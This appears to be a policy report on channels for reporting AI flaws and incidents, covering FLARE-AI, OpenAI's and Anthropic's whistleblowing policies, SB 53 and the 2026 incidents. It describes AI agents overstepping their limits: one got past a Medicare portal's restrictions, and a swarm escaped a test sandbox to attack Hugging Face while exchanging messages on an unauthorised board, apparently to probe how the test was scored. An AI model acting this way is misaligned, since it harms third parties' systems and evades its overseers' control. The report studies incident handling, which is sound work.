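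Research that Longpre and colleagues cite found that reports from outsiders improved the security of ordinary software and led companies to release fixes much sooner. That is encouraging for AI, but a software company can usually test whether its fix works, whereas a model retrained to answer the warfarin question correctly may still give wrong answers about other drugs.

### Five problems with the forms

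The study also covered eight systems that AI developers do not run. Two belong to the cybersecurity bodies CERT and CISA, and others belong to the research organisation MITRE, Mozilla and public databases of AI failures. The last, a reporting framework from the intergovernmental organisation OECD, is not yet a public form. Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

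They found five problems. People struggle to find the right channel, partly because a developer may have two or three e-mail addresses for different kinds of report. Some researchers post jailbreaks on social media instead. People also struggle to learn in advance what will happen to a report, or whether they can stay anonymous. Of the twelve systems, only the forms run by Anthropic, CERT and the AI Incident Database allow anonymity.

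Another difficulty is that some systems accept only reports of security weaknesses, and others only reports of harm that has already happened. Systems also classify harms differently, so two organisations may file the same report under different headings, which makes it harder to notice that other people have reported the same thing.

The forms also fail to collect information that would speed up triage, and a longer form doesn't necessarily collect more. OpenAI's user form has up to 15 fields and covers eight kinds of information, while its seven-field Bugcrowd form covers eleven.

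Developers need to know the model version, how the user accessed the model, and details such as whether the "extended thinking" mode of Anthropic's Claude was on. Staff who receive reports also want to know whether the flaw is already public, because other people may then be using it. Only CERT and Google ask about this.

A fourth problem is that reports tend to stay with whoever receives them first. Eight of the twelve systems have a process for sharing reports, including three of the four developer forms. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers make reports public or share them with competitors, even when the same attack could work on a competitor's model. The researchers studied forms and interviewed experts but did not inspect companies' records, so they could have missed private sharing.

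The last problem is material that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse images made by a model. Only the AI Incident Database's form had guidance on it. Google directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

The survey is more useful for finding faults in reporting forms than for estimating how common those faults are. The researchers chose twelve prominent systems, and only three of the operators are AI developers, so the results may not hold for Microsoft or Meta. Some of the researchers work at Google, CERT or Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These organisations receive AI incident or safety reports themselves, so the researchers who work there have inside knowledge but also an interest in the outcome.

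### One form that goes to several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to deal with these problems. Their form opens with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form blocks the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The form uses the other two answers to sort the report into one of four types: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The warfarin answer harmed nobody and involved no attacker, so it would be a hazard.

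The reporter then sees only the questions that fit that type. Six fields are required: the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, the time, and an identifier for the reporter. Contact details are optional. The man with the health app, who doesn't know which model it runs, could choose "unknown" instead of guessing.

The team added separate severity ratings for individuals and for society after academics pointed out that some flaws, such as subtle misinformation, may look minor to each person but become serious when millions of people encounter them.

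After completing the FLARE-AI form, the reporter can download the report or send it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, and the reporter chooses from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI then sends the same report to each chosen recipient, so the reporter fills in only one form and no single organisation controls what the others see.

A report sent to six organisations may go unread at all of them. Several have committed to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, but a connection only delivers the report. Researchers also warned the team that near-identical reports could flood the system, and machine-written bug reports could make that worse. Filing with FLARE-AI also doesn't fulfil a company's legal duty to notify a regulator, because the tool doesn't produce reports in the format that the EU's AI Office or other authorities require.

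Longpre and colleagues leave for future research whether FLARE-AI leads more people to report, and whether recipients handle its reports faster or coordinate better. Their evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. The participants pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the team then fixed. The current form is probably easier to use than the first draft, but the team did not test it against OpenAI's or Anthropic's forms in these sessions.

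FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, which protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal. This also makes its effect harder to measure, because researchers would need records from the recipients to count the reports and find out what happened to them.

### What happens to an employee's concern

Users and outside researchers can report only what a model does. An employee may also know that someone at the company saw the problem and decided to launch anyway. Suppose an engineer at the model's developer learns that a vice-president saw the test results on drug interactions and approved the release. If she complains about that decision, the people who read her complaint may work for the vice-president.

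OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January 2026, divides reports from staff into "Misconduct" and "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's Compliance team oversees both kinds of report and runs the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that the company opened in April 2024.

When someone reports misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or deliberately breaking a safety policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case. If the allegation is credible, an investigator collects documents, interviews those involved and takes the findings to the appropriate manager, who agrees on the outcome. OpenAI promises the reporter an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

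When an employee raises a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts and tries to establish whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they did. It may also take the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says that this process "is not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the employee when the review is over but sets no deadline.

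Compliance could therefore close the engineer's case quickly, without anyone putting the warfarin question to the model again, if it found that the vice-president had the authority to decide and had read the results. OpenAI has built this deference to the decision-maker into its procedure. There is a reasonable case for it, because informed people often disagree about what is safe enough, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule a safety team. The review would also catch one serious failure, where the test results never reached the person who approved the launch. But it is a weak check on someone who had all the facts and made a bad decision.

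How intake staff classify a report may determine whether anyone investigates it. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, as an example of a safety concern, but it lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who sees that a team skipped a required test usually can't tell whether the team did it on purpose, so whoever reads the report has to make that judgement early.

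Anthropic offers staff an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers catastrophic risks. The company commits to promptly investigate each report made through the anonymous channel, correct any breach it confirms, and document both the report and its findings. In early 2026, it also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026).

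This is a firmer promise than OpenAI makes for safety concerns, but it covers less. A dangerous decision that the policy allows is not a breach. The warfarin errors probably wouldn't be covered either, since the policy is about catastrophes.

Even when a report is in scope, it can be hard for an employee to show that the company broke its policy, because companies word these policies loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development.

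### Complaints about the people in charge

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy in doubtful cases, and receives reports that someone has broken it. These roles can conflict, because an employee who thinks a release broke the policy may be complaining to the officer about a decision the officer approved, based on the officer's own interpretation.

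Anthropic has reduced this conflict. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that supports insiders at AI companies, describes the earlier arrangement in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In December 2025, reports went to the officer, Jared Kaplan, and reports about his own behaviour went to Anthropic's president. Under a 2026 version of the policy, staff can choose between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

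The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, who, with the officer, makes the final decision on Anthropic's risk assessments. The board does receive quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, including unconfirmed ones, so directors can ask why someone dismissed a report. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may tell the public.

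OpenAI's board depends more on what staff choose to pass on. The company may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct, and Compliance may send a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy has no appeal procedure and no direct route to that committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. The policy also has no separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders, although the check for conflicts of interest may help. AIWI adds that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them into the policy.

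Neither company routinely shows individual reports to outsiders. Anthropic hires a third party about once a year to review whether it has followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover "substantive outcomes". A reviewer might confirm that Anthropic investigated a complaint promptly without examining whether it reached the right answer. Employees who want an outsider to examine the substance of a report have to contact one themselves. OpenAI tells its staff that they are free to contact outside authorities at any time, without informing the company first.

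Anthropic's arrangements are still more developed than those of most companies. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check a decision without having taken part in it. These scores measure what companies had written down, so some companies may have better unwritten arrangements, or may ignore their written ones.

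### The internal channel that California requires

SB 53 now requires any "large frontier developer", a category based on revenue and the computing power used in training, to provide a "reasonable internal process" for employees to report anonymously. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. FindLaw reproduces the provision.

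The company must update the employee every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

Under this exception, the company doesn't have to give a complaint to the person accused. But the law doesn't specify who should investigate. If an employee accused the chief executive, the company could leave the chief executive out of the quarterly briefing and still assign the case to someone who reports to the chief executive. The provision also doesn't require the company to show the reports to the state.

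An employee who distrusts the process can go directly to California's Attorney General, who has a hotline for whistleblowers. The law forbids the company to retaliate for such a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. If the employee sues over an action such as dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. These protections may also help the investigation, because an employee who keeps their job can still answer questions about the evidence.

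The duty covers few people and few dangers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be a large frontier developer in late January 2026. Others may have qualified since, or already qualified without outsiders knowing. The right to use the channel belongs to "covered" employees, whose work involves dealing with critical safety risks. The engineer would also struggle to show that a complaint about drug interactions concerns a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. One objection, made in a Tech Policy Press article, is that whistleblowers also need to be able to report catastrophic risks from lawful activities of the federal government.

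OpenAI's policy goes further than the law by letting all staff use the anonymous line. But AIWI found that it does not explicitly commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to officers and directors. SB 53 requires both for reports made under it, whether or not the policy mentions them. The omission matters mainly because an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect a monthly update, and so may not notice if none arrives.

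### What the companies publish and what they only promise

OpenAI has published its full policy for employees. Anthropic has published its procedure for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but not its policies on other kinds of misconduct. AIWI reported in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies.

Parts of Google's, Meta's and xAI's whistleblowing arrangements are public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Google's AI staff come under the code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet. Meta's code of conduct mentions a whistleblowing policy, and the company has an integrity line. xAI told the institute in a November 2025 survey that it had a policy but kept it private (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

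| Company | What outsiders can read | What the company promises or describes, without published results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The full policy for raising concerns | For misconduct, acknowledgement in 2 business days and an update in 30 days; for safety concerns, a review and possible escalation to a board committee |
| Anthropic | The procedure for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Prompt investigation; quarterly updates to the board; monitoring of the channel |
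| Google | Alphabet's code of conduct | Internal policies that it described in answers to a survey |
| Meta | Its code of conduct and harassment policy | An integrity line and a whistleblowing policy |

A company can rank near the top without publishing much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, and individual marks went up to 10. The gaps between the top three averages are too small to mean much. On how easily people can read the policy, OpenAI got 10, Google 2 and Anthropic 0. The scores predate Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision.

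Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, nevertheless praised Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy. Google had been more open in answering questions, but an employee deciding whether to report needs to read the rules. Of the five American companies, only Meta did not respond to the survey, so its low score may partly reflect missing information.

Outsiders know even less about how the channels perform. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy about measuring how well its channel works or reporting regularly on its use. Anthropic has committed to monitor compliance with its procedure, with internal and external reviews, and has informally shared some information about how much staff use its channel. Neither company has committed to regularly publish figures such as how many reports it receives and confirms. Without these figures, outsiders can't distinguish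 a channel that nobody trusts from one at a company with nothing to report.

Retaliation figures from other industries give employees some reason for caution about reporting internally. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their company. Most people report internally first, including 75% of those behind successful SEC cases in 2021, so internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier. The gap between 75% and 95% may reflect some extra risk, though the two figures describe different groups of people. AIWI advises employees with a serious concern to consult an independent lawyer before they use the company's own line.

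## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about where reports go?

Several times in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as by browsing websites and running commands. OpenAI's agents were behind two of these intrusions. OpenAI discovered one itself and wrote to the victim, an Australian government agency. In the other case, the victim, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, announced an attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible.

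### An e-mail to Services Australia

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and publishes Medicare statistics through a web portal. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent got past the portal's restrictions and read files that were not public. OpenAI was testing an experimental model internally and had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports a later statement from OpenAI that it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

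OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the Medicare intrusion. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it began searching its older training and evaluation records for other victims. The records totalled about 50 petabytes, so AI flagged material for people to read. The security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

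OpenAI then waited another 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. It told the press that it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its notice went to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

| Australian Eastern time | What happened | Time since the e-mail |
|---|---|---|
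| Thursday 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI's e-mail arrives | – |
| Friday 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds it in a "daily sweep" of the inbox and begins triage | 1.5 days |
| Monday 14 September | The team starts checking whether the weakness is real; the agency's head of information security alerts other technology executives | 4 days |
| Tuesday 15 September | Testers confirm the weakness; the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, at 5.26pm and takes the portal offline at 6pm | 5.6 days |
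| Thursday 17 September | The head of information security briefs the responsible minister's advisers | 7 days |
| Saturday 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 9 days |

The first readers were ordinary security staff, and the news took four days to reach executives who could act on it. Part of the delay came from a failure in how the mailbox was checked. If staff check an inbox at the same time every day, no message should wait more than 24 hours, but this one waited almost 36. Either Thursday's check missed the e-mail or it took place before 2.42am. The weekend then added to the delay. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, but its analysts became involved only on Monday night.

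In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office rated the design of Services Australia's procedures for investigating and responding to cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*. The audit covered much more than one inbox, so it doesn't explain this delay by itself.

OpenAI's wording probably also slowed the agency's response. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* quotes the opening, in which OpenAI said it was notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability". OpenAI recommended that the agency investigate, offered a briefing and signed off with "Best". It disclosed after the opening that one of its models had already used the vulnerability to read files and create one on the server. But the e-mail looked like the tip-offs that the inbox was set up to receive, and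 the staff treated it as one. They spent their first working day on it checking whether the vulnerability existed.

They then rated the incident "low" in impact. That is defensible by the usual standards of computer security, because the portal held statistics and nobody had found any sign that patients' records were involved. But the rating didn't reflect how unusual it was for a model doing routine research to hack a government server when it couldn't get an answer any other way. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later drew the same distinction, saying the direct implications were minor but the issue was still serious.

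A low damage rating may also explain why the country's AI specialists heard so late. On 19 September an aide to the minister texted the head of information security to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He said he had not, explaining that his team had focused on verifying the problem, fixing it and searching for further intrusions. The aide suggested briefing the institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

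The Australian Federal Police later told parliament that it had not received a formal report of a crime either, and had opened no criminal investigation. It saw no need for further action at that stage, so a formal report might not have changed much.

### What the extra month bought

OpenAI waited to get the facts right, but the notice it eventually sent seems to have contained an important error. The company wrote on 10 September that it had no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In its later statement, it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have used the word differently each time. Even so, the discrepancy matters to a security team, because anyone who holds a stolen credential can use it until somebody cancels it.

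The minister's written briefing of 18 September repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials. Services Australia staff were still checking their own logs that day to see whether the model had done anything OpenAI hadn't mentioned.

The portal also stayed open to the same attack throughout, and OpenAI knew about the weakness for more than a month before the agency shut the portal down. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found weakness and now take about ten hours. The article was compiled partly by AI from other outlets' stories, so these figures deserve some caution. Even if attackers actually take ten days, 29 days is a long time to leave a known weakness unreported.

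OpenAI's review found several Australian sites besides Medicare's portal, and they show why the company might have wanted time. At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information was meant to be accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a public mapping tool returned technical files and logs in response to an agent's requests. An investigator would need to know each site's rules to say which of these were intrusions.

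Some victims waited even longer than Services Australia to find out. One New South Wales department learned only in October that an agent had accessed its systems in June (Libatique, 2026, *Vendor AI breaches test how cyber notification clauses work in practice*).

### Hugging Face hears from nobody

Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of hacking skills and had escaped the closed environment meant to contain them.

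For those first days, OpenAI had nothing to report because it had not yet connected the attack with its agents. Hugging Face faced a different obstacle, because a company under attack by AI agents can't use the developer's reporting form unless it knows whose agents they are. A public announcement avoids this problem, since every developer can read it and check its own records. But it may also alert other attackers to a weakness, which is one reason security researchers usually prefer to report privately first.

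OpenAI identified its agents within nine days of the start of the attack on Hugging Face, compared with almost eight weeks for the Medicare intrusion. Hugging Face's announcement may have helped, but the attack was also much larger and so harder to overlook. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined it, while the Medicare intrusion involved a single agent reading files on a statistics portal.

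The announcement had one clear benefit for people outside Hugging Face. The incident led OpenAI to start the review that uncovered the Australian intrusions. Without that review, Services Australia might not have heard about the intrusion into its portal.

### Did the law require a report?

The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September 2026 that officials in California said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. The test below checks both events against each condition in California's definition of a critical safety incident and the EU's definition of a serious incident.

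| Condition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **California:** access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | Not met; nobody is known to have been hurt | Not met |
| **California:** loss of control over a model, causing death or injury | Control failed, but without injury | Same |
| **California:** harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage) | Not met | Not met |
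| **California:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | Arguable | Unlikely; the agent got around the portal's controls, with no known deception of OpenAI |
| **EU:** death or serious harm to health | Not met | Not met |
| **EU:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unlikely | Not met; the agency itself took the portal offline, as a precaution |
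| **EU:** breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Depends on whether the agents reached personal data | Unlikely; no known access to personal records |
| **EU:** serious harm to property or the environment | Depends on the damage, and on whether harm to computer systems counts | Unlikely |

In California, only the condition about deception is open to much dispute. METR found that some 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents certainly got around a control, but it is less clear whether they deceived OpenAI or OpenAI simply wasn't looking. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had set out to measure hacking, not deceit.

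Any deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, which is very different from trying to cause mass casualties. A worried official could reply that the requirement concerns what the behaviour demonstrates, and that hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack on a real company demonstrate a serious danger, whatever their aim. The officials' reading leaves a state office for AI emergencies without a right to hear about one of the year's best-known AI failures. That reading is defensible, because the deception itself is in doubt, but it isn't the only possible one.

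In the EU, any duty to report would come from Article 55 of the AI Act. The Act largely exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and OpenAI describes the model in the Medicare case as experimental and for internal use only, so that case may be exempt. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, offers a better argument for reporting the Hugging Face attack. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If that deadline applies when a company's own model breaches someone else's systems, and OpenAI became aware of the attack on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July. The AI Office has not announced any regular summary of the reports it receives, so outsiders can't easily learn whether OpenAI sent one or what it contained.

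Both laws mostly require reports only after severe harm, and neither event is known to have caused any. The lack of harm was partly luck, because the Medicare agent broke into a server that held statistics, and a model that behaved the same way could have broken into one that held patients' records.

### Australia's 18 recommendations

Albanese called the delay "way too long" and the way notice was given unacceptable, and his government ordered a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference*, issued on 24 September by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), asked for recommendations on what companies should have to report, at what threshold and by which route, and on how government bodies should pass these reports to each other. The department led the review with several agencies, including Services Australia, which therefore helped to examine its own handling of the e-mail.

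The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. It published them without the full report, which Albanese suggested was withheld for national security reasons. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises the recommendations on notification. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting that covers "misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents" (models acting against their developers' intentions and agents breaking into computers). Another is to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

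In a separate announcement the same day, the government went beyond those promises to "consider" and "explore". It plans to require frontier AI companies to notify it of incidents "rapidly", allow independent evaluation of their models and publish safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Ministers expect to introduce the legislation in 2027. They have not yet defined "rapidly" in hours or days, or said which models the rules would cover.

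A rule along these lines would have applied to the Medicare intrusion, because misaligned behaviour counts even if it injures no one. It might also apply to the agents that tried and failed to get around controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so the government will have to decide whether the regulator should receive a report of every such attempt.

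The recommendations also cover how the government handles reports. According to HeadTopics, agencies will get clearer instructions on reporting and escalating vulnerabilities and incidents, after Services Australia took four days to investigate OpenAI's notice and alert the Signals Directorate. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the review found Australia's cybersecurity protections "really good". The full report has been withheld, so people outside government cannot see how that judgement fits with the fact that an e-mail went unread for a day and a half.

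### How soon should a company speak?

Singapore has called for immediate notice of such incidents. OpenAI has said it notifies once it is "confident", but gave no deadline. The company adopted some time limits for telling the public. A ministerial aide's e-mail of 18 September, citing news reports, mentions six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. But if the company decides when an incident is ready, it also decides when the six-day period begins.

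Companies have legitimate reasons to wait before reporting an incident. A notice that names the wrong server wastes the victim's time, and one that overstates the damage may frighten the public. A company that reports before its lawyers know what happened may also give a regulator evidence for a fine. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes how Australia's parliamentary committee on AI addressed this last concern. In its final report, the committee recommended that regulators should not be able to base penalties on what companies are required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. Companies would then risk less by reporting early, but doing so wouldn't make them immune from penalties.

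The case for early notice is strongest when the victim can do something useful with very little information. Suppose OpenAI had written on 13 August that one of its models might have got into the Medicare portal on 19 June, and that it didn't yet know what the model had read. Services Australia could have taken the portal offline that week. If the alarm had been false, the public would have lost access to some statistics for a few days. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has since admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the Australian agencies informed as it learned more.

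"Immediate" still needs a starting point. In OpenAI's review, software flagged records and people then read them. If the reporting period starts when the software flags a record, receivers will get many false alarms. Starting it when a person reads the record and thinks an intrusion likely will produce far fewer, but a company could then delay reporting by leaving flagged records unread. A deadline for reading them would prevent that delay.

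The two kinds of notice also have to be handled differently. An early notice is incomplete. Someone has to read it at any hour, decide whether to act before the facts are in, and keep the case open so that later corrections reach the same file. That person also has to tolerate false alarms and not hold honest mistakes against the sender, or the sender will wait longer next time and send the notice through a lawyer. A security team that waits to confirm a weakness before escalating anything, as Services Australia's did, would gain little from an early notice.

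When a company reports an incident late, the receiver gets a finished account and has to decide whether to believe it. By then the company may have changed the model, and the victim may have deleted its logs. In September, Services Australia was searching for traces of something that had happened in June. The receiver also has to act faster, because the company's delay has left less time to respond safely.

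A legislature could require a short warning first and a full account later, much as the EU allows an incomplete first report for high-risk systems. The warning should go to both the regulator and the owner of the affected system, who can fix the vulnerability. It would help only if both had staff able to use it. After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where investigators for serious AI incidents would come from.

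### What a better channel could have changed

About 88 days passed between the intrusion into the Medicare portal and the evening when Services Australia took the portal offline. OpenAI hadn't detected the intrusion for the first 54 days. For the next 29, it knew or was finding out, and had no clear duty under an AI law to tell anyone. Services Australia had the e-mail for the last five and a half days. If someone there had read it at 2.42am and had the authority to act immediately, the total would have been about 6% shorter.

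An intake channel can't do much about an event that nobody has noticed. Better monitoring by developers, and by the owners of systems that AI agents might attack, would do more. But a channel can help when one victim's report leads a developer to look for other victims, as happened after the attack on Hugging Face. That could happen more often if a channel accepted reports from victims who don't know whose agent attacked them and its staff asked all large developers to check their records.

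The second period, when OpenAI knew and said nothing, is mainly a matter for legislators, who decide what companies must report and by when. A well-designed channel can help a little by accepting tentative reports and giving companies a named person to call. But OpenAI already had government contacts. According to HeadTopics, Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company sent its e-mail, and the government still had no formal notice.

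Intake design could have made the most difference once the e-mail arrived. OpenAI sensibly reported a security weakness to a mailbox for security weaknesses. But the e-mail also reported that an AI model had broken into a government system, and the staff who read that mailbox had no evident instruction to forward this to anyone else. A form with one extra question, asking whether an AI system had carried out the intrusion and whose it was, could have sent a copy to the AI Safety Institute on the first day instead of the ninth.

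## Should reports go to one place or to several?

Services Australia received a notice that at least three other Australian offices needed, and it took up to nine days to reach them. One possible remedy is a central office for every report about AI. People who propose one may have any of these in mind:

- one entry, so that reporters have a single form, address or telephone number to use;
- one store, so that every report ends up in the same database;
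- one decision-maker, so that a single office decides what to do about each report.

A reporting system can have a single entry point, a single store of reports or a single decision-maker without having the other two. FLARE-AI, a form that sends one report to many recipients, has one entry point but no central store, and the recipients make the decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one store for reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, but the reports reach it by many routes, and airports, airlines and manufacturers each decide what to do about them. OpenAI alone decides whether to change its models, but users and security researchers report to it through separate forms.

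| Channel | Entries | Stores | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | One | No central store | Many |
| FAA wildlife strikes | Many | One | Many |
| OpenAI's forms for users and researchers | Two | Apparently two | One |
| US National Response Center | One | One | Several |

### One telephone number for oil, chemicals and trains

The US Coast Guard staffs the National Response Center day and night. Callers can report spills of oil, chemicals, radioactive material or biological agents, as well as railroad incidents and suspicious activity in US waters, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *National Response Center*. Someone who sees a derailed tank car leaking into a river doesn't have to work out whether it is a railway or a pollution matter.

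The center's staff collect what they can about the size of the spill and who is responsible. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and communications* (2011) requires them to relay every notice of a spill immediately by telephone to the On-Scene Coordinator, an official the government has already assigned to that area. They also send a copy to any federal body that has an agreement with the center, and they alert the federal disaster agency, FEMA, if the event could become a major disaster.

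These rules leave the center's staff almost no discretion to close a report about a spill, which may matter more than having a single telephone number. If one office both receives and filters all reports, a single mistake there can keep a serious report from everyone else. The center's staff instead relay reports to the coordinator, who judges them and has to deal with the false alarms.

The caller doesn't need to know who that coordinator works for. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills* explains that EPA leads the federal response inland and the Coast Guard leads it on the coast, while other departments handle spills at their own facilities.

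People who report AI problems need this kind of help even more. In the EU, the right authority for the man with the warfarin question depends partly on whether the same company made the app and the model, which he doesn't know. But a central AI office would have a harder job than the Coast Guard. A spill's location is often enough to identify the right coordinator. To route the warfarin report, staff would have to find out which model the app runs, and only the app company may be able to tell them. They would need the power to ask the company, or permission to send the report to every authority that might be responsible.

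Even the National Response Center hasn't replaced all other channels. EPA's *How do federal and state agencies get notified* points out that most states have their own reporting requirements, so a company that has called the center may still have to notify the state. A national entry point for AI reports in the United States would have the same limitation unless federal law overrode the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois.

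### Merging duplicates and finding patterns

The argument for sending reports to one place is that some problems become visible only when analysts combine many reports. The FAA's wildlife strike database, which holds many small events, is a good example. *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (FAA, 2025) counts 22,372 reported strikes at 809 US airports in 2024, an average of fewer than 28 per airport. That is too few for most airports to learn much from their own records.

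The combined records show that the rate of damaging strikes near the ground has been stable since 2000 at airports certified for passenger service. The rate has risen at those airports for strikes above 1,500 feet, and so has the rate at smaller airports used mainly by private aircraft. The FAA concludes that airports and the aviation industry need to do more about birds outside the airport boundary.

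People filed more than one type of report for about 3,600 wildlife strikes in 2024, or 16% of that year's total. Staff at the US Department of Agriculture merge the duplicates and add strikes from sources other than the FAA's online form, according to the FAA's *Annual Wildlife Strike Report*. Without this merging, a strike that both a pilot and an air traffic controller reported would count twice, and more diligent reporting would make flying seem more dangerous.

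AI reports would be harder to merge than bird-strike reports. Two reports about the same aircraft at the same airport and minute almost certainly describe one collision, and the Smithsonian Institution's feather laboratory can often identify the bird from its remains. Two complaints about bad drug advice may be worded differently and come from different apps, even though the same model wrote both answers. Staff can connect them only if both reports record the model and version.

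Asking the same questions everywhere may matter more for finding patterns than sending every report to one office. Wei and Heim describe a "federated" arrangement, in which government, companies and non-profits all use one reporting standard but run their own systems. Analysts could combine the records later if the operators were willing to share them. That is a lot to assume, because there is little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors now.

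### Different people know different things

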